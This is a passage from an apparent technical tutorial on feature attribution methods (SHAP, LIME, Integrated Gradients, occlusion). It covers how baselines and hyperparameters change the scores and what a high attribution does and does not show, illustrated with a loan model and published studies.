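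A second experiment isolated the baseline's effect. Higgs and colleagues kept the network and Integrated Gradients the same but changed the baseline from the mean state to an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe. With the mean baseline, attributions were about equal in the two lobes. With the extreme baseline, they were close to zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe. A variable could therefore look important just because its value was far from the chosen baseline. Higgs and colleagues map this change but don't measure its size, so the experiment demonstrates the effect but can't show how much of the disagreement elsewhere comes from baselines.

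SHAP gave attributions that resembled the plain gradient when its background consisted of real states close to the one being explained. This makes sense because comparing a state with its close neighbours is nearly the same as measuring the effect of a small change.

### How many background rows SHAP needs

SHAP usually fills in missing features from a random sample of the training data, so a different sample gives different scores even if the model and the case stay the same. In the loan model, this can change the ranking. Suppose half of all past applicants have the values (0, 0, 0) and half have (2, 1, 0). Over the whole population, income gets 1 and the guarantor gets 0.75. The guarantor ranks above income if fewer than 40% of the sampled rows are (0, 0, 0). That happens in about 17% of samples with 10 rows, about 2% with 100 rows and practically never with 1,000.

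Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on hospital data in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients and explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they drew 100 different samples. These are some of their results:

| | 100 rows | 500 rows | 1,000 rows |
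|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of scores for age, summed over patients | 153.3 | 22.2 | 11.2 |
| Variance of scores for heart rate, summed over patients | 26.7 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| Agreement on which quarter of the ranking a feature belongs to | 0.868 | 0.904 | 0.924 |
| Agreement on the exact order of neighbouring features | 0.432 | 0.557 | 0.644 |

In the last two rows, 1 means perfect agreement. The SHAP documentation suggests a baseline of 100 rows. That was enough to place most features in roughly the right part of the ranking, but the exact order still varied even with 1,000 rows. The top and bottom of the ranking were more stable than the middle. These rankings are based on scores summed over thousands of patients, so a single patient's ranking could be less stable. The study used only one dataset and one network.

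Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, looked at individual cases with 100 background rows. In a German credit dataset, a model confidently predicted that an applicant was a bad risk. One run of SHAP ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. Another run ranked three different features highest: savings, checking account status and credit history.

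Besides the background, the limited sampling of feature combinations was probably also a cause. With 16 features there are 65,536 combinations of known and unknown features, and the software evaluated at most 1,024, also chosen partly at random. The two largest datasets in the study had only 8 and 10 features, so the same limit covered every combination. On these datasets, changing the explanation's random sample still caused more disagreement than retraining the model.

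Computing time grows in proportion to the number of rows in the background. For one credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases with 100 rows. With 1,000 rows, the same job would take about ten days. Yuan and colleagues advise running a small trial with 100 rows first and then using as many as computing resources allow.

A common shortcut is to group the training rows with the k-means algorithm and use the group centres as the background. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree better, but the scores could differ sharply from those based on the full training data. The centres are a different set of reference points, so even stable scores may not give the comparison the user wanted. A user explaining only a few cases can avoid the sampling problem by using all the training rows. Otherwise, it is worth repeating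 the calculation with several samples and reporting how much the scores vary.

### Is baseline dependence a defect?

*VARSHAP* (2025) calls it an "inherent flaw" of SHAP that changes in one part of the data can alter the attributions of a case far from them. In its simulation, each patient's outcome was initially X₁ + 0.2X₂. When this relationship was changed only for one distant group, the SHAP score of X₂ for a patient outside that group went from positive to negative. The paper concludes that SHAP may misrepresent the local factors behind an individual prediction.

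This is a fair complaint if the user wants to know how the model behaves near that patient. But SHAP compares a prediction with the average, and the average had changed. An applicant with a debt of 1 owes more than people with no debt and less than people with a debt of 2, so the sign of the comparison should change. The experiment also retrained the model on the new data, so the background may not account for the whole difference.

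Mamalakis and colleagues see this dependence on the baseline as an advantage because different baselines can answer different scientific questions. On this view, users are at fault when they leave the baseline unstated or present one result as the only correct explanation. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

Stating the baseline works well for loans and climate maps, where each baseline describes a person or a period that the reader can picture. It works less well for photographs. Few people with a question about a photograph of a killer whale want to compare it with black, blurred or random pixels, so stating the baseline doesn't tell them what the scores mean. Disclosure also does little to protect against a lender who tries many baselines and reports the most flattering one. The user should therefore choose the baseline based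 on the purpose of the explanation, before seeing any attributions.

A report should give the baseline's values in their original units and the model's output for it. For a background distribution, it should also give the source of the rows, their number, the sampling method and the model's average output. If another reasonable baseline would change an attribution's sign or the top-ranked feature, the report should include that too. For the loan applicant, the lender could write: "This applicant scores one point more than someone with income 2, debt 1 and no guarantor, who scores 1. The whole difference is due to the guarantor. When the comparison is with someone who has no income, debt or guarantor, income contributes most."

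## Setting and reporting the other hyperparameters

Most attribution methods have other settings besides the baseline. Some change what the scores measure, while others only change how precisely the software computes them. A setting is of the first kind if the scores would still depend on it even with unlimited computing power.

| Method | Settings that change the question | Settings that change only the precision |
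|---|---|---|
| LIME | Neighbourhood width, bins or image regions, penalty | Number of altered copies, random seed |
| Occlusion | Patch size and shape, replacement content | Distance between neighbouring patch positions |
| SmoothGrad | Noise level | Number of noisy copies, random seed |
| Integrated Gradients | Baseline | Number of steps |
| Sampled Shapley values | Value function, background distribution | Number of sampled orders or combinations, random seed |

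SmoothGrad is the usual name for the noise-averaged gradient described earlier.

The user has to justify the choice of neighbourhood or patch size by the purpose of the explanation, because more computing can't show which is right. For steps and samples, the user can raise the number until the scores settle. The nine survey respondents who found it unclear how to set a method's parameters may therefore have had two separate problems, of which only setting the number of steps or samples has a technical solution.

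### Neighbourhood size

Users of LIME have to decide what counts as near the input. Take the income term of the loan model, min(income, 2), for the applicant with income 3. Fitting a straight line to evenly spread incomes around 3 gives these slopes:

| Range of incomes | Slope |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.16 |
| 0 to 6 | 0.26 |

Each slope is the best fit for its range. The slope of 0 suits an applicant who wants to know about small changes. The slope of 0.26 summarises the model over all incomes from 0 to 6, but it wrongly implies that this applicant would lose 0.13 points if their income dropped from 3 to 2.5. The line with this slope accounts for only about 60% of the variance in the income term, and a user who reports the slope should report this figure too.

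LIME's version for tables divides each feature's range into bins (four by default) that each contain an equal share of the training data. It then draws altered copies from all the bins and records only whether each value falls into the same bin as the original. It fits the surrogate's line to these yes-or-no records rather than to the incomes themselves.

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) calculated the coefficients this procedure gives for a linear model. They weighted each copy by exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where D is its distance from the original and ν is the bandwidth. A feature's coefficient is then its weighted average contribution inside the original's bin minus its weighted average contribution outside the bin.

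Suppose a model's output is simply the applicant's income, measured in standard deviations from the average, and incomes follow a normal distribution. An applicant with income 0.5 is in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The model's slope is 1 everywhere, but the formula gives very different coefficients:

| Bandwidth ν | Average income inside the bin | Average income outside the bin | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
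| Very large | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.46 | −0.11 |

With a wide bandwidth, the copies outside the bin include many low incomes, so the coefficient is positive. As the bandwidth shrinks, copies with incomes below 0 lose most of their weight, while those just above 0.67 keep more because they are closer to 0.5. At a bandwidth of 0.69, the two averages are equal and income's coefficient is zero. Below that, the coefficient is negative, even though more income always raises the output.

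The coefficient disappears when

ν² = s² × (x − m) / (m − μ)

where x is the feature's value, m is the middle of its bin, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the sampled values. This can only happen if x is further from the mean than m is, and on the same side.

Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated the effect on the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, with eight more features that the model ignored. With a bandwidth of 1 and 10,000 copies, LIME's coefficients were about 11.4 for x₁ and −4.1 for x₂, although the model's two slopes are equal in size. With a bandwidth of 0.53, the coefficient for x₂ dropped to zero, while the one for x₁ did not. More copies would not have helped, because the coefficient for x₂ converges to zero as their number grows. They advise against reading much into the size of LIME's coefficients, and found no principled rule for choosing the bandwidth.

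LIME's default code weights copies by how many of their features fall into a different bin, so these exact numbers don't apply to it. But according to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), a follow-up that analyses this code, its coefficients can also vanish at certain bandwidths. The follow-up also shows that the explanation depends on the original input only through its bins, so a small change in income makes no difference unless it crosses the edge of a bin, and then the explanation can change completely. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) considers the default bandwidth of 0.25 unsatisfactory, partly because other values can give different coefficients.

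LIME's penalty on large coefficients matters less. With 5,000 copies and a wide bandwidth, Garreau and von Luxburg found that the default penalty of 1 gave almost the same results as no penalty, whereas a penalty of 1,000 pulled the coefficients towards zero. With a narrow bandwidth, the copies' weights are so small that even the default penalty starts to have an effect.

### Steps and samples

One common way to approximate Integrated Gradients is to evaluate the gradient at the end of each of several equal steps from the baseline to the input. For the loan applicant with income 3, debt 1 and a guarantor, two steps from the all-zero baseline use the points (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (3, 1, 1). The slope for income is 1 at the halfway point and 0 at the end, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 3 gives an attribution of 1.5 instead of the correct 2. More steps give better results:

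| Steps | Income | Debt | Guarantor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.95 | −0.475 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 200 | 1.995 | −0.4975 | 0.5025 | 2 |
| Exact | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Every row passes the completeness check, even the first, in which all three scores are wrong. Income's score is too low by as much as the other two scores together are too high. The user can discover the error only by increasing the number of steps and seeing the scores change.

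Scores can also stop changing before they are correct. For the earlier applicant with income 100, Integrated Gradients wrongly gives income an attribution of 0 with both 10 and 20 midpoints, so a user who compared the two results would think the scores had converged. Only the completeness check reveals the error here, so users of Integrated Gradients should run both checks.

For Shapley values, software often samples only some of the orders in which features can join. In the loan model, a single order gives either (2, −1, 1) or (2, 0, 0), depending on whether debt joins before the guarantor. Both add up to 2, so the scores satisfy completeness even when the software samples too few orders. The standard error of the debt score is 0.5/√M for M random orders, so reducing it from 0.05 to 0.005 requires increasing M from 100 to 10,000.

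Garreau and von Luxburg proved that LIME's coefficients, as computed by the default code, also stabilise as the number of altered copies grows, and they recommend taking as many copies as possible. Their guarantee is weak when the bandwidth is below 1 and there are more than about ten features, because it then requires a very large number of copies. A user who lowers the bandwidth should therefore check again that the sample is big enough.

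### The SAM study of image classifiers

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), an early systematic study of these settings, tested seven methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs: the gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation. Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest area that destroys the classification when blurred. The study used GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of each. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small, deliberately misleading changes to pixels.

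Bansal and colleagues changed one setting at a time and compared the resulting heatmaps:

| Method and setting | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, random seed | Five seeds | Maps changed with the seed alone |
| LIME, altered copies | 500 and 1,000 | Maps differed |
| Occlusion, patch width | 5 to 53 pixels | Maps changed more than in the SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation tests |
| Meaningful Perturbation, blur radius | 5, 10 and 30 | More blur made maps noisier for the ordinary ResNet but smoother for the adversarially trained one |
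| Meaningful Perturbation, iterations | 10 to 450 | Maps varied dramatically for ordinary networks, while the search settled within about 10 iterations for adversarially trained ones |
| SmoothGrad, noisy copies | 50 to 800 | Maps were nearly constant for adversarially trained networks and less consistent for ordinary ones |

A test with a tennis ball on a black background shows why patch size matters. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave blank maps, because hiding a small part of the ball barely affected the classification. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, large patches marked an area bigger than the ball. Both maps were computed correctly. The blank one shows that no small part of the ball was essential, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the ball didn't matter.

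Bansal and colleagues also measured the maps' accuracy, for example at locating the main object. For a typical image, the standard deviation of the localisation score across settings was 51% of the average score for ordinary networks and 31% for adversarially trained ones. Changing the patch width by one pixel left the maps almost identical, but this score still varied by about 10%.

Researchers usually report accuracy as an average over a whole dataset, which hides most of this variation. If a new seed raises the score for some images and lowers it for others at random, averaging over 1,735 images shrinks the variation by a factor of about 42, the square root of 1,735. A method can therefore have a stable benchmark score and still explain the same image differently each time it runs.

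Averages do reveal settings that shift the scores of most images in the same direction. When Bansal and colleagues compared dataset averages, changing LIME's number of image regions caused 130.5 times as much variation in one accuracy score as changing its seed. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of settings, since using larger regions changes the question being asked about every image. For Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of iterations caused 74 times as much variation as changing the seed, even though the number of iterations is a precision setting. This is probably because, for an ordinary network, stopping after 10 iterations ends the search long before it settles, which affects all images in a similar way.

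Smoothing can also make different models look alike. Increasing the number of noisy copies made the ordinary ResNet's SmoothGrad maps up to 1.4 times as similar to the adversarially trained ResNet's plain gradient maps. Bansal and colleagues warn that this could mislead users. Some of the added similarity may come from both maps being smooth, but a clean SmoothGrad map is not evidence that the network is insensitive to noise.

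Adversarial training can make explanations more stable, but it lowers accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet classified 56% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. The training also didn't consistently stabilise LIME or occlusion, perhaps because these methods change whole regions and the training only covered small changes to pixels. The networks are now old, and the study kept Integrated Gradients at 100 steps, so it provides no evidence about the effect of step count.

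### Patches and replacements in flood detection

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, show how strongly the choice of patch and replacement can affect an explanation. They studied a network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They replaced one part of the image at a time and measured how much the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the area the network had marked as water. A positive score means the replaced part supported the prediction, and a negative score means it worked against it.

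They compared squares 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, and irregular regions of similar size that follow outlines in the image. Larger patches received larger scores because replacing more of the image changes the prediction more. Scores from different patch sizes are therefore not comparable. A large square over a narrow river also covers the land on both sides, so you can't tell from its score whether the river or the land mattered. Regions that follow the river's outline reduce this problem. Small squares do too, but covering a 512 × 512 image without overlap takes 4,096 squares that are 8 pixels wide, compared with 16 that are 128 pixels wide.

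Schlegel and Hänsch then kept the patch at 32 pixels and changed what they put in it:

| Replacement | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Lowest value in the image channel | Mostly positive scores, higher for land than for water |
| Average value of land | Scores whose signs depend on the scene |
| A random value based on nearby pixels, or a patch from another image | Similar to the average value of land |
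| The same pixels in random order | High scores along the borders between water and land |

Water looks dark on radar, so a patch set to the lowest possible value resembles water. Putting it on land adds something like a false pool as well as removing information. Shuffling the pixels keeps their brightness but destroys their arrangement, so it mainly tests whether the network needs clear borders.

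The choice of replacement could even reverse the signs. In one group of scenes, mostly wide rivers and large stretches of water, replacing patches with average land gave water positive scores and land negative ones, while shuffling did the opposite. The difference makes some sense, because turning water into land removes evidence of water, whereas shuffled water still looks like water. But a reader who saw only one of the maps, with no mention of the replacement, could draw the wrong conclusion about what the network relies on.

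Schlegel and Hänsch tested the maps by removing the highest-scoring regions first and measuring how quickly the network's water map got worse. With the lowest-value maps, the water map stayed fairly accurate until they had removed at least 60% of the image, so the top-scoring regions were not the ones the network depended on. The maps based on average land did much better in two of the five groups of scenes but not in the other three, and no replacement was best in every group.

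The test also depends on the choice of replacement. Schlegel and Hänsch first tried noise, but the network marked the noisy regions as water regardless of what had been there. They then replaced water with average land and land with average water, which may favour the maps that also use average land. They formed the five groups partly from the scores that this replacement produced, so some of the differences between groups result from how the groups were formed. The study covers one network and one dataset.

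Schlegel and Hänsch also describe related work on images. Pihlgren and Främling (2025) found that how an image is divided into regions and sampled can affect explanations more than the formula that turns the outputs into scores. Bluecher and colleagues (2024) measured a model's confidence in its original class after replacing part of the image, because unrealistic replacements tend to lower confidence wherever they are placed. Users can calculate the same figure to compare possible replacements.

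### Tuning settings on a benchmark

Researchers sometimes choose settings by trying many values and keeping the one with the best test result. Li and Ting (2025) did this in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*. The method they tuned scores a feature by how typical its value is of the predicted class, minus how typical it is of the other classes. A width setting decides how close two values must be to count as similar. For each of ten datasets, they kept the width that did best when they removed the top-ranked features from 100 validation cases or added them back.

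The best widths ranged from about 0.007 to 22 standard deviations. At 0.007 only almost identical values count as similar, while at 22 nearly all values do. Li and Ting tuned the competing methods in the same way, so the comparison between methods is reasonably fair. But the same score means different things on different datasets, and readers need to know the width to interpret it. The narrowest width was at the edge of the range they searched, so a narrower one might have done better on that dataset.

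Training-data attribution, which scores training examples instead of features, is also sensitive to hyperparameters. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* that raising one method's regularisation term from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled its quality score. This score measures how well the attributions predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the training data.

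The best settings differed between datasets and depended on each other. For example, some of the methods compress the model's gradients to save computing time. With little regularisation, compressing the gradients less made one method worse, but with tuned regularisation it made the method better. Someone who varied only the amount of compression while keeping regularisation low would have wrongly concluded that less compression makes the method worse.

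Retraining many models takes too much computation for routine tuning, so Wang and colleagues developed a way to choose the regularisation without retraining. They could define success because a retrained model shows what the training examples contributed. Feature attributions have no comparable test that everyone accepts. A good benchmark result shows only that a setting suits that benchmark, so the user still has to explain why the benchmark matches the purpose.

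### A sensitivity sweep

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes measuring sensitivity by explaining the same input with different settings and comparing the results. It also describes finding stable regions of settings by looking for the point where explanations stop changing. However, stability alone doesn't justify a setting. In the loan example, the slope for income is 0 for every range centred on 3 and no wider than 2 to 4, but this doesn't show the effect of income at lower values.

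A user can run a sweep as follows:

1. List every setting, including the defaults, and separate those that change the question from those that change only the precision.
2. Choose the main value of each question setting from the purpose, along with a range of other reasonable values, before looking at any scores. The size of the relevant objects can guide the patch width, for example, and the measurement error can guide the noise level.
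3. Double the number of steps or samples until no score changes by more than a chosen tolerance. The tolerance should be smaller than any difference between scores that the report will mention. For random methods, use at least five seeds at each level. Check completeness too if the method should satisfy it.
4. Vary the question settings one at a time, and then vary together those that may affect each other. Repeat step 3 at the ends of each range.
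5. Compare the results case by case, looking for changes in sign, in the top-ranked features and in the size of the scores.

Take SmoothGrad on the loan applicant with income 3, and add normally distributed noise to the income only. The gradient is 1 for copies whose income falls below the cap of 2 and 0 for the rest, so we can calculate the exact average and how much it would typically vary between seeds:

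| Standard deviation of the noise | Exact average slope | Variation with 50 copies | Variation with 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | ±0.02 | ±0.002 |
| 1 | 0.16 | ±0.05 | ±0.005 |
| 2 | 0.31 | ±0.07 | ±0.007 |

More copies reduce the variation between seeds but don't bring the slopes of 0.02, 0.16 and 0.31 closer together. If the lender knows incomes to within about 0.5, the first row applies, and the report can add that the slope rises to 0.31 with four times as much noise. The guarantor's slope is 1 in every row, so its top ranking doesn't depend on the noise level.

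A report should list every setting, including the software version, the seeds, and any clipping or absolute values applied to the scores. It should then give the range of each important score over the reasonable settings, separately from the variation between seeds. If a score changes sign within that range, the report should state which settings make it positive and which make it negative, rather than average the results. When testing all the settings on thousands of cases would take too long, the user can test them on a random sample and on every case the report discusses individually.

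## Reading a high score

With the settings reported, the user can put the scores into words. Depending on the method, a high score can mean a steep slope, a large share of a difference, or a large drop on removal. Take an applicant in the loan model with income 1.5, debt 1 and a guarantor, who scores 1.5, and use an all-zero baseline:

| Method | High score | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
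|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Income: 1 | A raise of 0.1 would add 0.1 to the score. | A raise of 1 would add 1. (It would add 0.5, because of the cap.) |
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values | Income: 1.5 | Income accounts for 1.5 points of the difference from someone with no income, debt or guarantor. | Doubling the income would add another 1.5. (It would add 0.5.) |
| Occlusion | Guarantor: 1 | Without the guarantor, the score would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. | The guarantor supplies two thirds of the score. (By the same reasoning, income supplies all of it.) |
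| LIME, with all eight combinations weighted equally | Guarantor: 0.5 | Among the altered copies, those with the guarantor scored 0.5 higher on average. | Losing the guarantor would cost this applicant 0.5. (It would cost 1.) |
| Permutation importance | Income: high | Shuffling incomes makes the model's predictions much less accurate. | A model trained without income would be much less accurate. (Another feature might carry the same information.) |

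The last column lists mistaken claims about the model or its training. People also draw broader conclusions from a high score, three of which are especially common.

### "The feature is associated with the target"

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which this inference fails. A model predicts a target y from two features, x₁ and x₂, where x₂ is independent of y and x₁ = y − x₂. For example, y could be an object's true weight, x₁ the reading on a faulty scale, and x₂ the error subtracted from the true weight. The best model is x₁ + x₂, which recovers y exactly.

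If y = 1 and x₂ = 5, then x₁ = −4. With a zero baseline, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give −4 to x₁ and +5 to x₂. The highest score therefore goes to x₂, which carries no information about y on its own, just as knowing only the scale's error does not help someone guess the weight.

The feature x₂ is a suppressor variable, meaning that it helps a model predict by removing noise from another feature. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model corrects for age. Age can therefore get a high score even though older people are no more likely to have the disease.

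Ignoring all but the highest scores doesn't solve the problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, studied a case where x₁ is the target plus noise and x₂ is pure noise. If the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the weights of the best linear model have the ratio

w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

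With c = 0.8, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 1, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's.

Haufe and colleagues use these examples to define the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a feature significant importance only when the feature is statistically associated with the target. A method with this property may still give zero importance to a feature that is associated with the target.

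They list these methods as lacking the property:

- the gradient, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and the related deep Taylor decomposition
- LIME
- Shapley values and SHAP, in both the interventional and the conditional version
- permutation importance
- partial dependence plots, which show the average output for each value of a feature
- counterfactual explanations

Conditional SHAP is on the list even though it takes correlations into account. Suppose that y and x₂ are normally distributed with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 5. If x₂ comes first, it adds nothing, because it carries no information about y. If x₁ = −4 is known first, the expected output is −4/26, or about −0.15, and learning x₂ raises it to 1. Averaged over the two orders, x₂ adds 0.58, more than the 0.42 for x₁.

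Testing on held-out data doesn't expose a suppressor either, because a suppressor improves predictions. Permutation importance exposed the features in the earlier pure-noise example only because they were useless. Here, shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error by 50, and shuffling x₁ raises it by 52.

Some methods give the suppressor a score of zero in these linear examples. One is the "pattern" of a linear model, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the scale example, the output equals y, so the covariance is 0 for x₂ and positive for x₁. According to Haufe and colleagues, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends this idea to nonlinear models.

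*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) compared many methods on simulated images of 8 × 8 pixels. The left half of each image contained information about the class, while the right half contained only noise, some of which also affected the upper left corner. A linear classifier could use the right half to remove this shared noise from the corner. The study measured how often each method ranked an informative pixel above an uninformative one, where guessing would score 0.5. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6 even when the classifier was nearly perfect, while the pattern method came close to 1.

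This benchmark counts a pixel as important only if it is associated with the class. It therefore measures how well a method finds informative pixels, and a method that correctly shows what the classifier computes must score badly on it.

A defender of the criticised methods can make the same point about the scale. Changing the x₂ field from 5 to 4 while leaving x₁ alone lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the model uses x₂ and the score is true to the model. Haufe and colleagues' claim that interventions on x₂ would not even affect the output holds only if x₁ changes too, as it would if the scale's real error changed. An engineer who wants to know what happens when the error field fails and sends a zero needs the score of 5.

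Haufe and colleagues respond that knowing a model computes with a feature is often not enough. A hiring model with a large weight on sex may be exploiting a link between sex and job performance, or it may be subtracting a sex-related distortion from another input so that its output does not depend on sex. *Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about image watermarks. A model may use a watermark as a shortcut to the answer or only to remove noise, and attributions alone cannot distinguish the two.

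The property is also too strict as a general definition of importance. Martin and Haufe (2026) point out in *cc-Shapley* that features can be informative together without being informative alone. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent coin flips with values −1 and 1, and let y = x₁ × x₂. The two features together determine y, although neither is associated with it alone, so a method with the property would have to score both as unimportant.

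A high score therefore supports the claim that the model uses a feature. Anyone who also wants to claim that the feature is associated with the target can test this in the data, without an attribution method.

### "Changing the feature will change the output that way"

A high positive score for income does not necessarily mean that earning more would help an applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference can be no better than guessing when the attribution method is complete and linear, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP are. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

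In the theorem, a user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by up to δ from its present value. There are two candidate answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and the user has to choose between them from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the probability of choosing correctly when the first answer is true, and specificity is the same probability for the second. Both refer to the worst case among all the models the user considers possible. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

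specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both measures, and always answering "it rises" scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. No way of interpreting the attribution can do better than these strategies.

Four models that use only income show why. For an income of 3 and a baseline of 0, any complete method attributes f(3) − f(0) to income:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Attribution | Effect of a small raise from 3 |
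|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ × income | 0 | 2 | +2 | The output rises |
| min(income, 2) | 0 | 2 | +2 | None |
| min(income, 5 − income) | 0 | 2 | +2 | The output falls |
| 5 − income | 5 | 2 | −3 | The output falls |

The first three models have the same attribution, but a raise has a different effect in each. The last two are identical for all incomes above 2.5, yet their attributions have opposite signs. A complete attribution depends on the output at the baseline, which can be far from the region the user is asking about.

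The theorem applies when the feature can vary continuously around its present value, the baseline lies at least partly outside the region in question, and the user cannot rule out models that combine any of the candidate behaviours near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such combinations. With a linear model, which cannot, a user who knows the baseline can work out the slope from the attribution.

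A worst-case result doesn't show how often the inference fails in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the simple models axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that at x = 1 the attribution and the slope have different signs in more than a quarter of the models. For example, the signs differ in 31% of the models if n = 2 and, over the baseline distribution, x averages 0 and x² averages 0.75.

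However, the result needs a condition on the average of x that its statement omits. With a single baseline of 0.8 and n = 2, which the statement allows, the signs differ in only about 2% of the models. This makes sense because the difference between two nearby outputs usually has the same sign as the slope between them.

They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test examples. One task was to tell whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, with changes of up to 10% of the feature's range. Another was to identify the features the output was most sensitive to.

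SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all five methods performed about as well as guessing.

Part of the poor result on the first task comes from the experiment's assumption that a higher attribution indicates that raising the feature will help. Even in a linear model, the sign of an attribution reverses when the feature is below the baseline. Integrated Gradients used the average as one of its baselines, and about half of all values are typically below average, so with that baseline the assumption would fail about half the time in such a model.

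The other baseline for Integrated Gradients was each feature's minimum, which avoids this problem because no value in the data lies below it. It generally did better than the average baseline, though often not much better than guessing. The experiments are therefore good evidence against interpreting the sign of an attribution as the direction of an effect, but weaker evidence about what a more careful user could learn.

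The theorem also does not affect several uses of attributions. Complete methods still correctly divide up the difference from the baseline, and users who know more about the model's shape may be able to rule out the misleading cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably indicates whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

For larger changes, they recommend asking the model directly. An applicant with income 3 who is considering a raise can have the lender enter incomes of 3.1, 3.5 and 4 and compare the outputs. To find out whether a feature matters at all within a distance δ, the user can try n random values. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature. A change of size ε at one point then has to leave traces at neighbouring points too, so random values are likely to find it. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the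 probability of detecting such a change is

1 − (1 − 2ε / (L × δ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries detect the change with 92% probability. But the number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the paper estimates that a probability above 90% requires about 20,000 evaluations. Direct queries therefore suit questions about a few named features much better than searches through a whole image. They also raise the earlier problem of unrealistic inputs if the feature could not change on its own.

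### "The feature causes the real outcome"

Even a correct prediction of how the model's output will change does not show what will happen in the world. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a simulated test for diabetes in which patients have eaten breakfast. Their blood glucose is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the rest, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. When Martin and Haufe calculated Shapley values for the predicted risk, a large breakfast received negative scores, as if it protected against diabetes.

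The prediction itself is right. A patient with a glucose of 130 has a 97% probability of diabetes if they ate 30 units of carbohydrates, but only 0.2% if they ate 90, because the larger breakfast explains the high glucose. Eating more would still not make anyone healthier.

Glucose is a collider here because both breakfast and diabetes influence it. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but they become associated once the glucose level is known. Suppressors arise the same way in the earlier examples.

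A collider can even reverse the sign for a feature that raises the risk. In a second simulation, a high body mass index (BMI) made diabetes more likely, but its Shapley values implied that it made diabetes less likely. Once a patient's blood sugar is known, a high BMI is an alternative explanation for it, so the predicted risk of diabetes goes down.

To make a causal claim, a researcher needs to know which variables influence which, usually in the form of a causal graph. The graph has to show whether the feature is a cause or an effect of the outcome. A symptom can predict a disease very well, but treating the symptom may not cure the disease. The researcher also has to account for common causes. For example, losing a job can lead to both more debt and missed payments, so some of the association between debt and default may come from unemployment. Data alone usually cannot settle these questions,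 so the researcher also needs experiments or expert knowledge.

Martin and Haufe propose a version of Shapley values that uses the graph. It measures how much a feature x reveals about the outcome Y after an intervention has set the other known features S to given values:

E[ Y | x, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

The term do(S) stands for the intervention. Artificially setting a patient's glucose breaks its link with breakfast and diabetes, so the carbohydrates now get a score of zero. The method assumes the graph is correct and contains no hidden common causes. It also requires fitting two models for every feature and every set of other features, which quickly becomes impractical.

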